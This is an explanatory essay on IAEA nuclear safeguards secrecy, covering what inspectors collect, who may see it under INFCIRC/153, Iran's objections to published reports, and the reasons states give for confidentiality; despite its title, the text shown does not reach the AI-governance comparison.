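# Nuclear Safeguards Secrecy and Public Accountability, and What They Suggest for an AGI Authority

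## What does the IAEA learn about a country, and who receives it?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that governments do not turn nuclear material meant for power stations and laboratories into weapons. These checks, called safeguards, consist of bookkeeping, inspections, and monitoring with cameras and other instruments. In June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

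The work gives the IAEA a close view of other countries' nuclear industries, and its agreements oblige it to keep most of what it sees confidential. Anyone outside who wants to judge the inspectors, or the countries they inspect, has to do so from a small part of the evidence. How much of a problem that is depends on what the information consists of and who gets to see it. (In United States law, confusingly, "safeguards information" is a different category, which covers the guards, barriers and other physical protection of nuclear plants and materials.)

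Inspectors need a state's consent. Rockwood (2013) notes in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* that joining the IAEA does not by itself bind a country to accept safeguards; the country has to conclude an agreement. Most have done so because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, in which states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The model text for these comprehensive safeguards agreements is IAEA circular INFCIRC/153, which appears in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Its stated objectives are "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterrence of diversion through the risk of early discovery.

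The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) calls a quantity of nuclear material significant if, once it goes missing, nobody can rule out that the state has made a nuclear explosive from it. Detection is timely if it comes before the state could convert the material into a usable form.

### One year at one plant

The operator of a factory that makes fuel for power reactors from low-enriched uranium logs every batch that arrives or leaves, with the measurements behind each figure, and keeps the records for at least five years. The operator reports to a national authority, and the government sends the figures to the IAEA. These figures are the core of the state declaration, which is what a government reports to the IAEA about its nuclear material, facilities and related activities. Under the model agreement, the report on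 each month's changes is due within 30 days of the end of the month. Many governments now file through a secure web portal, which 127 states had joined by June 2025.

At the end of the accounting period, typically about a year, the operator counts and weighs everything on site. Suppose the factory began with 100 tonnes of uranium, received 300 and shipped 290. The books should now show 110 tonnes. The count finds 109.8. The gap has an official name, and the sum behind it is simple:

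material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

In this invented case, 200 kilograms are unaccounted for. The scales might be inaccurate, the material might be left in the pipework, or somebody might have taken it. Nobody can tell which from the figure alone, so the model agreement has the IAEA state the amount with its limits of accuracy.

Inspectors check the operator's numbers. They normally give at least a week's notice for routine visits to a factory like this one. The minimum is 24 hours for plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and they may make some visits unannounced. They compare the plant's records with the declaration, make their own measurements, check that seals are intact and take samples. The samples go to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria or to one of 26 partner laboratories. Staff then compare the operator's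 results with their own, looking for consistent bias as well as outright gaps, and the IAEA reports its results to the state.

Finally, the IAEA judges the country as a whole. Its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes the procedure. Every state with an agreement has its own evaluation group inside the Department of Safeguards, led by a "country officer". The group compares everything the IAEA knows about the state, looks for inconsistencies, and follows them up with the government. It then writes an evaluation report, which an internal committee reviews before making a recommendation to the Director General, who heads the staff. Once a year, the Director General reports the findings for all states to the Board of Governors.

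The IAEA draws two main kinds of favorable conclusion about a country. The stronger, which it calls the broader conclusion, is that *all* nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. The weaker covers only the *declared* material. The distinction dates to February 1992, when the Board confirmed that inspectors should check whether declarations are complete as well as correct. A declaration can be accurate about everything it lists and still omit a facility. To look for undeclared facilities, the IAEA needs more information and wider access than the basic agreement provides. A further agreement, the Additional Protocol, provides both, and 144 states had one in force by June 2025.

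The European Union noted in a June 2026 statement to the Board, published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, that the IAEA had drawn a conclusion for Ukraine for 2025, for example, but again could not draw the broader one because wartime conditions kept it from verifying certain material that Ukraine had declared earlier. The IAEA had found nothing to suggest a proliferation concern. It draws no conclusion at all for some countries. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA drew conclusions for 175 of 190 states that year, after more than 3,000 verification activities in the field. The other 15 still had an old form of agreement, meant for countries with very little nuclear material, that suspends the IAEA's right to verify anything there. Even a favourable conclusion is what the IAEA calls credible assurance, and the agency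 does not claim that it is absolute.

### What is in the files

The great majority of the IAEA's information comes from states and from its own inspections and measurements. In 2014 the IAEA said it received around 700,000 entries in accounting reports and about 2,100 declarations under Additional Protocols each year.

Those accounting entries make up the material inventories, which record how much uranium, plutonium or thorium a site holds, in what form and in which accounting area. A government might want them hidden because a thief could use them to locate the material. Governments also supply plant designs, which cover a facility's capacity, layout and material flow. A competitor could use these to copy a process, or a saboteur to plan an attack. A state that considers a drawing especially sensitive can ask the IAEA to examine it on the state's own premises, so that no copy goes to the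 agency's headquarters in Vienna.

Inspectors also collect information themselves. Cameras record activity around stored material, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container or a piece of equipment. Some of these systems send data to headquarters without an inspector present. Someone planning to divert material could use the data to find blind spots in the monitoring. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with swabs, and laboratories analyse the particles for traces of undeclared material or processes. A state may want the results kept confidential because a few particles can reveal technical details of its work, including work that the rules allow.

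The IAEA also uses outside sources. It reads scientific papers, patents and trade journals, and it buys satellite images. In 2014 it had contracts with about 20 commercial suppliers and also used free services such as Google Earth. Anyone with the money could buy many of the same images, but a government that saw a list of the places the IAEA had chosen to look at would learn which sites had aroused suspicion.

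Intelligence from other states is the most sensitive information the IAEA receives, though it is a very small part of the total. After checking, the IAEA has found some of it accurate and some of it not credible. To follow up such a lead, the IAEA first approaches the accused state directly. The government that supplied the information will usually want it kept secret because the details could expose an agent or a method of collection.

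### Who sees what

Four bodies matter here besides the inspected state. The Secretariat is the IAEA's staff, including its inspectors, and is led by the Director General. The Board of Governors consists of 35 states and decides whether a country has failed to comply with its agreement. The General Conference includes all member states, which Rockwood counted at more than 150 in 2013. The UN Security Council is outside the IAEA and becomes involved in serious cases.

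The Board can report a country to the IAEA's members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly without proof of a bomb programme. Under the model agreement, it need only find that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Director General may also address the Security Council without such a finding. In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Grossi (2025) recalled describing the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear programme in detail to both the Board and the Security Council.

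The IAEA can also send a report on a single country to all its member states while officially keeping it from the public. Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026) described a confidential report on Iran that the IAEA had sent to member states and Reuters had seen.

| Recipient | What it normally receives | Where the rule or practice appears |
|---|---|---|
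| The inspected state | Inspection results and the IAEA's conclusions about its material | *NPT Briefing Book 2026* |
| The Secretariat | The full files, though each employee may see only what his or her duties require | IAEA, 2014 |
| The Board of Governors | The restricted Safeguards Implementation Report each year, and reports on particular countries | IAEA, 2014; Grossi |
| All member states | Some confidential reports on particular countries, and findings of non-compliance | Dawn; Rockwood |
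| The UN Security Council | Findings of non-compliance, and briefings from the Director General | Rockwood; Grossi |
| The public | A yearly statement of conclusions, with background and a summary, once the Board agrees | IAEA, 2014 |

The Board's consent, shown in the last row, is a real step in the procedure. In June 2026 Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna formally asked for the release of the statement for 2025 and its background. The imaginary fuel factory's twelve months of batch records, samples and camera footage reach the public as part of a single sentence that covers its country and every other country in the same category.

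### Openness to inspectors, openness to the public

People who debate safeguards secrecy tend to use "transparency" for two things. One is a state's openness to inspectors, meaning whether it files full declarations, answers their questions and gives them access to sites. The other is the IAEA's openness to the public, meaning whether it publishes its findings and how it reached them. When the IAEA wrote in 2025 that it would keep up a dialogue "to further increase transparency and build confidence", it meant a dialogue with states.

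A country can show IAEA inspectors a great deal while its own citizens learn nothing from it, since everything it shows the inspectors goes into a closed file. If a government had shut the inspectors out, the IAEA could publish every page it held on the country and readers would still learn little about what was going on there now. Publishing more can even reduce what the inspectors learn, if a government shows them more because it trusts them not to publish.

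Accountability requires more than either. In a widely used definition from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Here, accountability is public when the forum is the public or its representatives. Publishing a report provides an explanation, but it doesn't give anyone the right to ask further questions, and it doesn't impose consequences on the actor.

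By this standard the IAEA does answer to its member states. At the Board in September 2013, several of them raised doubts about a new method for planning inspections country by country. The Secretariat held six technical meetings with member states over the following year, and in August 2014 the Director General answered in a document of about sixty pages. Member states also approve the budget and choose the Director General, so they can impose consequences if they dislike an answer. A private citizen could take part in that exchange only through a government. The Director General's reply was marked for restricted distribution, but a law blog, Arms Control Law, put a copy online.

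## What do the rules let the IAEA disclose?

On paper, the rules let the IAEA disclose very little. Most of the restrictions come from paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, whose text is in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Iran and the Board of Governors read the last of the paragraph's three sentences very differently.

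### Paragraph 5, clause by clause

The rules first require the IAEA to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets and any other confidential information that comes to its knowledge.

The IAEA also "shall not publish or communicate to any State, organization or person" any information it obtains in connection with the agreement. This ban is much broader than the duty of care, because the information doesn't have to be a trade secret, or even sensitive. Read literally, it prevents the IAEA from telling newspapers even a trivial detail that an inspector notices, such as a fuel factory's repainted gate.

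As an exception to the ban, the IAEA may give specific information about safeguards in the state to the Board and to staff who need it for their work, "but only to the extent necessary" for the IAEA to meet its responsibilities under the agreement. The paragraph does not specify who decides what is necessary. In practice, the Director General decides whenever he drafts a report, and the Board can ask him for more information. The exception does not mention the Security Council or the many member states without a seat on the Board.

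Only the last sentence of the rule deals with disclosure to the public. The Board may decide to publish "summarized information on nuclear material" under safeguards if "the States directly concerned agree". Even then, the summary can cover only the material, not a plant's design or a government's refusal to admit inspectors.

These rules bind the IAEA but not the inspected state, which can publish its own declarations and letters whenever it likes. They also don't obviously bind newspapers, or a third government that receives a report about another state, because none of them are parties to the agreement.

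Other parts of the model agreement keep information from reaching Vienna. Under paragraph 8, the IAEA may require only the minimum information it needs to do its job. The same paragraph, which allows sensitive designs to be examined on the state's premises, requires the state to keep the drawings available for re-examination. Paragraph 9 requires the IAEA to arrange inspectors' visits so as to protect industrial secrets. It also lets a state object to individual inspectors, though the Board can step in if repeated refusals impede inspections.

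Paragraph 14 covers a state that withdraws nuclear material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine reactor fuel. The state must tell the IAEA the material's total quantity and composition, but the arrangement may not involve "classified knowledge of the military activity".

Limits like these protect information better than a promise of confidentiality, because nobody can leak a drawing from the IAEA if the agency never held it. But if a new question comes up years later, the IAEA can't check the drawing again without the state's cooperation.

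### The staff and the 1997 regime

Separate rules apply to IAEA staff. Iran collected many of them in a letter to the Director General, which the agency circulated as INFCIRC/954, *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). The letter is a useful guide to the rules, although it is advocacy and Iran chose the quotations.

Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, forbids the Director General and staff from disclosing "any industrial secret or other confidential information" they learn through their official duties. The ban is "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency", so inspectors can still report a worrying discovery to their superiors. A resolution of the first General Conference repeats this condition.

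Staff Regulation 1.06 goes further and covers any non-public information staff know from their jobs. They may share it only as part of their duties or with the Director General's authorisation, and they need his written approval to publish anything based on it. These obligations continue after they leave. According to Iran, departing employees must also affirm that they aren't taking any confidential safeguards documents with them. But an employer has much less power over someone who has left. Iran asked the IAEA to investigate what it described as repeated complaints about a former head of the safeguards department.

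The Additional Protocol gives inspectors more access and adds protections for sensitive information. Under Article 7, a state can request "managed access", which means agreeing on arrangements for a visit that protect such information, such as covering equipment before inspectors enter. Article 15 requires the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure, which must include principles for handling confidential information, conditions of employment, and procedures for dealing with breaches or alleged breaches.

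The committee that negotiated the model Protocol assumed that the Board would adopt such a regime before or together with the Protocol. The Board endorsed a first version (GOV/2897) in March 1997 and asked for more detail. A group of experts chaired by Steven McIntosh of Australia reviewed a draft that November, and the Board later adopted the resulting version (GOV/2959).

According to Iran, a state may ask the IAEA to classify a particular document as "safeguards confidential", and the IAEA may never declassify that document without the state's consent.

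The 1997 rule concerns particular documents that a state has asked the IAEA to classify, and it isn't clear that it extends to a report that the Director General writes himself. The IAEA marks those reports "for official use only", or with a restriction on distribution, rather than "confidential". Iran objected to this practice and asked for a "confidential" stamp on every report about its nuclear programme. If that stamp made the rule apply, Iran, rather than the Board, would have the final say over publishing them.

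### From the Board to the Security Council

A finding of non-compliance lets the IAEA share information more widely. Under paragraph 19 of the IAEA's model agreement, the process starts when the Director General reports to the Board. The Board must consider how much assurance the safeguards have provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to offer reassurance. If it still finds that the IAEA cannot verify non-diversion, it may report the matter under Article XII.C of the Statute. In urgent cases, paragraph 18 lets the Board call on the state to act without delay, even during a legal dispute between the state and the IAEA.

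The Board *may* report the matter, and it can delay doing so. The Iranian news site Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a condensed Persian version of a Director General's report, gives a chronology of the most recent case, Iran's. On 12 June 2025, the Board found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement, because it had repeatedly failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several locations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, the United States joined on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month.

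In a January 2026 letter, the IAEA warned Iran that if it provided neither information nor access, the agency would be unable to conclude that Iran's declared material had stayed in peaceful use. On 10 June, the Board adopted a resolution that used the test in paragraph 19 and stated that the IAEA could not verify non-diversion. But the Board did not send the case to the Security Council, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026).

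The Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the original finding. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States introduced the resolution, and thirteen other countries cosponsored it, according to the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The Board asked the Director General to send its resolutions and his own report to the IAEA's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The referral was the Board's first of Iran in 20 years, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

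Even before the referral, the Security Council was receiving the Director General's reports on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, including *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), at the same time as the Board. In November 2025, the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's safeguards agreement and on the relevant Council resolutions, and these also go to both bodies at the same time. The referral probably did more to change the formal standing of the case than to inform the Council.

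### How a restricted report gets out

The Director General normally finishes a report on Iran shortly before a quarterly Board meeting. According to Iran, the IAEA distributed these reports in 2021 through GovAtom, a member-state website with more than 1,000 users, some of whom had left their countries' missions in Vienna but still had active accounts. Iran pointed out that the safeguards agreement mentions only the Board, and it wanted the IAEA to stop sending the reports to anyone else.

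Because so many people can read the reports, the press learns of their contents quickly. The Director General's report of 27 February 2026 was for official use only, but Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* described it the same day, including the IAEA's estimate that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the attacks of June 2025. The Board derestricted the report (decided to make it public) five days later, on 4 March, and it is now available as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). An earlier report with the same title, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), took eight days to be derestricted, from 3 to 11 September.

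The Board has had a policy on releasing its documents since 1996, but it still decides case by case whether to release these reports, and governments ask for their release during the debate. In November 2024, the same four Western governments asked for a report to be "derestricted and made public", along with the resolution they hoped the Board would adopt (UK Government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2024). The United States made a similar request a year later (U.S. Government, *U.S. Statement*), and the four governments asked again in June 2026 (UK Government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026).

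The Board's own resolutions start out under the same restriction, so they also have to be released. The resolution it adopted that month, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), has "For official use only" on its first page.

The report of 13 November 2026 got out even faster. By 10:24 that morning, an Italian magazine's website was carrying Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), with quotations. Iran had declared the plant, which is at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA had planned to inspect it on the day the bombing began. CNA's version of the story, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), quoted the IAEA's admission that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

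Other outlets focused on the correspondence between Iran and the agency. Iran had told the IAEA that month that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of military attack, the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

Tabnak published the most detailed of these accounts, a condensed version that follows the report's own numbered paragraphs and gives the dates of letters on both sides. It also covers the regular vehicle traffic that the IAEA had seen in satellite images near the entrances to the Isfahan tunnels, and a plan to move spent fuel at the Bushehr power station to a new dry store in 2027. Tabnak is an Iranian outlet, but Iran's official view is that nobody should publish this kind of detail without Iran's consent.

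The Board discussed Iran on 19 November (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). By then, the restriction on the report had little practical effect. The four Western governments quoted the Director General's findings in their joint statement, and Israel National News published the quotations that day in *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

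The Board may have since released the official text, but this is unconfirmed. The cases from September 2025 and March 2026 suggest it would do so within days. The wait matters little to readers who only want the main findings, but it matters more to those who need the official text to check a quotation or see what the journalists left out.

IAEA documents can also become public through the UN Security Council. In 2021, Iran complained that the Council had released IAEA reports on the 2015 nuclear deal before the agency's Board had decided to release them.

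### Iran's case against publication

Iran argues that most of this disclosure is illegal. Its safeguards agreement contains the same restrictions as paragraph 5 of the model agreement, and in the 2021 IAEA circular it based its argument on the last sentence of those restrictions, which covers summaries.

Code 5 of the subsidiary arrangements, an annex to Iran's safeguards agreement, lists what the IAEA may publish in summary. The list includes the amounts and types of nuclear material "in terms of effective kilograms" and the names of the facilities that contain it. The IAEA's reports give much more detail than this, including quantities in grams and descriptions of how facilities are built and run.

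Iran then argued that the Board's decision alone isn't enough to publish even a proper summary. It said the states directly concerned must also agree, so no report on Iran should be published without Iran's official consent. Iran wrote that the IAEA may be legally responsible for the breach if it publishes anyway.

In the letter, Iran also wanted the Director General to leave detailed results out of his reports and technical briefings altogether, arguing that the Board does not need them. It suggested a commission to settle disputes about confidentiality, like the one at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Iran had already complained in September 2005 that Western media always got the reports before the Board met, and it says that disclosures have put its security at risk.

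The argument is weakest on what the Board itself may see. The agreement allows the IAEA to tell the Board whatever is necessary. In November 2025 the Board asked for the location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment level of Iran's uranium, and for an inventory of centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. The Board has to decide whether Iran is complying, and it could hardly do that with only a list of facility names.

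Iran's argument against publication is stronger. The rules explicitly require consent, and "440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%" is surely information about nuclear material. Reading the last sentence of paragraph 5 as covering only summaries of material, and not reports on a government's conduct, would weaken the Board's case. The report would then fall under the general ban, which has no exception for disclosure to the public.

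A better reply is that the ban applies to information the IAEA has *obtained*. When the Director General writes that he can't verify a stockpile, he is giving the IAEA's own judgement, which it didn't obtain from Iran. It would also be odd if a state could veto any public account of its own non-compliance. These arguments support publishing the IAEA's conclusions well, but they support publishing quantities in grams or extracts from Iran's letters much more weakly. The Board's power to report non-compliance doesn't settle whether the IAEA may publish such details either, because sending a document to the world's governments is not quite the same as publishing it.

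The remaining possible basis for disclosure is practice. The Board has released these reports repeatedly, and several of its members routinely ask it to. In treaty law, the way the parties apply an agreement can help establish its meaning, but only if it shows that they agree on that meaning. The parties to Iran's safeguards agreement are Iran and the IAEA, and Iran has had objections on record since 2005. The Board's practice therefore shows how the Board reads the rule, but it is poor evidence that Iran ever accepted that reading.

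Under paragraph 22 of the model agreement, either side can take an unresolved dispute to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. The paragraph excludes disputes over a finding under paragraph 19, but it seems a tribunal could hear a complaint about the publication of an ordinary quarterly report. The thirteen proposals at the end of Iran's letter did not include arbitration.

### What 159 effective kilograms would tell a reader

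Suppose that Iran got its way on the level of detail, and the IAEA published its uranium stock only in effective kilograms. This is a special safeguards unit, which the model agreement defines in paragraph 104. For enriched uranium, the formula is:

effective kilograms = mass in kilograms × enrichment²

Enrichment, the share of the uranium that is the fissile isotope uranium-235, is written as a decimal, so 60% is 0.60. If all of Iran's stock before the June 2025 attacks is treated as 60% material, it comes to 440.9 × 0.60 × 0.60, or about 159 effective kilograms.

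Squaring the enrichment gives highly enriched uranium far more weight. A kilogram at 60% counts for as much as 294 kilograms at 3.5%, a typical level for power reactor fuel. That is reasonable for a unit that is supposed to reflect how sensitive the material is. The trouble is that very different stocks come out at the same number:

| Mass of uranium | Enrichment | Effective kilograms |
|---|---|---|
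| 195.9 kg | 90% | 158.7 |
| 440.9 kg | 60% | 158.7 |
| 3,968 kg | 20% | 158.7 |
| 129,570 kg | 3.5% | 158.7 |

The bottom row describes about 130 tonnes of fuel for power stations. The second row describes Iran's actual stock, which by the IAEA's measure would be enough for 10 nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. A newspaper reader who saw "159 effective kilograms of uranium" couldn't tell which of the two Iran had.

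Code 5 also allows the IAEA to disclose the type of material, but how much this tells the reader depends on how finely the IAEA divides the types. The label "uranium" alone doesn't narrow the possibilities. If the IAEA separates high-enriched from low-enriched uranium, usually at 20%, the reader can at least rule out the reactor fuel. The material could still be anything from four tonnes at 20% to 196 kilograms at 90%, which is roughly the enrichment a bomb needs.

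Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If Iran enriched all 440.9 kilograms from 60% to 90%, ignoring losses, it would have about 294 kilograms, and the published figure would rise from 159 to 238. The figure would rise by the same amount if Iran stayed at 60% and produced another 220 kilograms. Both stocks would be labelled "high-enriched uranium", so outsiders couldn't tell from the published total whether Iran had made weapons-grade material or more of what it already had.

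## Why do states want safeguards information kept secret?

Iran bases its case against publication on the wording of its safeguards agreement. Governments had reasons for wanting that wording, but it covers much more information than those reasons justify keeping secret. For example, the risk of theft is a good reason to hide which vault currently holds a country's plutonium, but not how many inspections the IAEA carried out in 1998.

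Defenders of secrecy make six main arguments. They say that without it, states would refuse inspections, competitors would get trade secrets, other countries could use plant designs to build weapons, attackers could use information about locations, intelligence agencies would stop passing on tips, and early publicity would make disputes harder to settle or tempt others to cheat. Each argument is for keeping particular facts from particular people, and problems arise when someone uses it to defend a different kind of secret.

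### Would states refuse inspections?

A government that expects its secrets to leak will refuse inspections or accept as little inspection as it can, so inspectors will see less and miss more. If this is right, a promise of secrecy makes inspections more effective, even though it looks like a favour to the inspected state.

Governments have weakened controls to protect themselves. Ozga (2001) writes in *The Principles of Nuclear Control* that in the talks on the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, states protected their economic and political sovereignty by pushing aside measures that would have helped control.

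Something similar happened in February 1992, when the Secretariat proposed that countries report their stocks, production and trade of sensitive nuclear equipment. Japan opposed the proposal, Canada objected to reporting production, and the United States objected to reporting production and stocks. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reports that the Secretariat had dropped production and stocks from the proposal by May. These countries may not have objected out of fear of leaks, since much of this equipment came from private companies outside normal nuclear regulation.

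Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, turn the worry into a model. They imagine two hostile governments. One might arm in secret, and the other wants to watch it closely enough to make cheating a bad bet. Leaving out the discount that the model puts on future payoffs, the monitoring has to satisfy this condition:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the two sides' combined gain from a deal, which is the most the cheater can lose. G is the cheater's gain from the new weapons, and k is the cost of the effort.

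Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. Cheating is then worth 5, and the expected loss is 1 + 9τ, so monitoring has to catch a cheat at least 44% of the time.

There is also an upper limit on openness. Inspectors who search a military base for banned weapons also learn where its defences are thin. Past some level, the inspecting government would do so well in a war that it would rather attack than keep the deal. If that level is 60% in the example, any openness from 44% to 60% will work. If it is 30%, which is below the 44% minimum, no level of inspection is both sufficient and safe, so there is no deal.

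The historical cases are reasonably consistent with the idea that states resist inspections because they fear what rivals would learn. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces for fear of exposing weaknesses. The great powers did limit battleships and other capital ships, which their spies could count without inspections. Iraq later obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in the three settings they studied made up almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure includes all the arming in those races, not just the part caused by fear of inspections.

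Confidentiality can raise the upper limit. If inspectors work for an international agency and keep what they see confidential, a rival government can learn that a base contains no banned weapons without learning where its defences are weak. This extends the model, which includes only the two governments. But it works only if the details are kept from rival governments. Keeping them out of the newspapers is only a means to that end, and it achieves nothing if an inspector reports to his own country's spies.

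Under this model, many safeguarded sites also probably need little of this protection. Coe and Vaynman expect only a mild conflict between openness and security where the sites are large, few and civilian, and the country's press already reports on most things. They contrast a ban on *producing* nuclear material, which inspectors can check at reactors and enrichment plants, with a ban on turning it into weapons, which could take them into many military bases. Inspecting the imaginary fuel factory, which a private company runs in an open country, would reveal very little that could help an enemy win a war.

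A country in the Non-Proliferation Treaty would break its promise to accept safeguards if it refused them. A threat to refuse is more believable when the IAEA wants something extra, such as an Additional Protocol.

So the argument justifies keeping hostile states from learning about military weaknesses that inspectors happen to see, until the inspected state has fixed them. If extended further, it could justify keeping anything secret, because a government can threaten to refuse to cooperate over any publication, including that of its own violations. The threat alone doesn't show that publication would do any harm.

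### Trade secrets

The commercial argument is that inspectors see processes that companies have spent years developing, and some inspectors come from countries with competing companies. A firm can't take a secret back once a competitor has it. The IAEA should therefore keep such information from everyone who doesn't need it for safeguards.

West Germany and Japan, which had growing civilian nuclear industries and no nuclear weapons, pressed this concern when governments negotiated the original model agreement in 1970–71. They were still pressing it in the 1996–97 talks on the Additional Protocol, which would give the IAEA far more information. Japan complained in July 1996 that the draft promised a "stringent regime" of confidentiality without providing any mechanism, and pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an annex on confidentiality. Germany wanted the strictest possible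 protection and later proposed that every member state treat a leak by an IAEA employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws.

Rosenthal and colleagues trace other countries' ideas through the committee's records. Spain wanted the text to spell out the IAEA's responsibility if information leaked. South Korea proposed an independent commission to check that inspectors followed the rules. Brazil pointed out that inspectors who talked after leaving the IAEA would be hard to prosecute, and tried to use this to justify giving the agency less information.

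The Secretariat agreed that its rules might need strengthening but didn't want to fix the practical details in a treaty. As it wanted, Article 15 leaves those details, including what happens after a breach, to the Secretariat and the Board. Germany and Iran, which rarely agree in this field, both insisted that information from the older agreements get the same protection.

It is hard to tell whether there was a real problem to solve. Spain, while asking for stronger wording, said that the IAEA had never had any trouble over confidentiality. Rosenthal and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they knew of no case in which the agency had broken its duty to protect commercial and other confidential information. The rules may have worked, or the fear may have been exaggerated. Leaks could also have gone unnoticed, because a competitor who had copied a process from an inspector's notes would be unlikely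 to reveal it.

The negotiators allowed managed access, which lets a state cover up equipment during a visit, on only three grounds: to protect information that could spread weapons technology, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, and to protect commercially sensitive information. They rejected "classified" as a ground because it was too vague. The state decides what is commercially sensitive, but the IAEA decides what its inspectors need to do, and the state can't use commercial sensitivity to stop them from doing it.

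The trade-secret argument justifies secrecy towards competitors, including companies in friendly countries. It covers information such as process details, production costs and customer lists. Cost figures become outdated within a few years, while a good process may stay valuable for decades. A government's total stock of plutonium isn't a trade secret in the normal sense, and neither is its refusal to let inspectors into a building.

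### Bomb-making and break-ins

Publishing a plant design could have worse consequences than lost sales. Drawings of an enrichment plant would save time for a country that wanted to make weapons material. The IAEA exists partly to stop such countries, so it should keep these drawings secret rather than let its inspectors' files become a source of the technology.

Keeping information secret seems justified when it could help a country build nuclear weapons, even if the inspected state is willing to release it. If a government wanted to publish its centrifuge drawings, its consent would not protect the neighbours of whoever used them. The rule that lets the IAEA Board publish summaries when the states concerned agree would therefore be the wrong test for this kind of information. Age doesn't make a design much safer to publish, because one that no company would buy any more could still suit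 a country that is starting with nothing.

However, few safeguards facts would help someone build a bomb. Knowing how a machine works would help, but knowing how much uranium it processed last year or whether inspectors found a broken seal would hardly help at all. Some designs have also already appeared in patents and scientific papers, so keeping the IAEA's copies of those secret protects nobody.

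Publishing the IAEA's material inventories would also make an attack easier to plan, because a thief or an air force would know where to go and what to expect there. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* makes the general point that information showing whether a country is complying can also reveal targets.

How much secrecy protects a nuclear site depends on who might attack it. A gang of thieves probably has no satellites and no seat on the IAEA's Board, so keeping a storage plan out of the newspapers could stop them. A government with a good air force may have its own pictures of the site and may also receive the IAEA's restricted reports. Iran alleges that disclosures have endangered its security, but withholding a report from the public does little to stop a government that can already read it.

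The precision of the information also matters. Nobody can hide a nuclear power station, and even the restrictive list that Iran relies on lets the IAEA name the facilities that contain nuclear material. The dangerous details include which room holds the material, when a truck will move it and when the guards change shifts. A transport plan is sensitive only until the truck arrives, while a storage plan stays sensitive until somebody moves the material or rebuilds the store.

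### Tips from intelligence agencies

Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity, while international inspectors have the legitimacy to go to the site and check. The inspectors therefore need tips from intelligence agencies. A government will stop giving tips if the details get out and expose its sources, so the IAEA has to keep them secret.

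Two American political scientists, Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, have done the most detailed work on why states want this information kept secret. They argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that a government that catches another cheating gains from exposing it, but can lose its source of information if the target reacts by, for example, moving its equipment, switching phones or arresting the informant. They call this a disclosure dilemma.

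Carnegie and Carson give the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States publicised its intelligence on Soviet missiles in Cuba. This helped President Kennedy enormously, but a CIA memorandum of March 1963 complained that American intelligence had revealed so much that the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". States can avoid this problem by sharing intelligence with an international organisation that can act on it without spreading it, which Carnegie and Carson compare to a bank vault.

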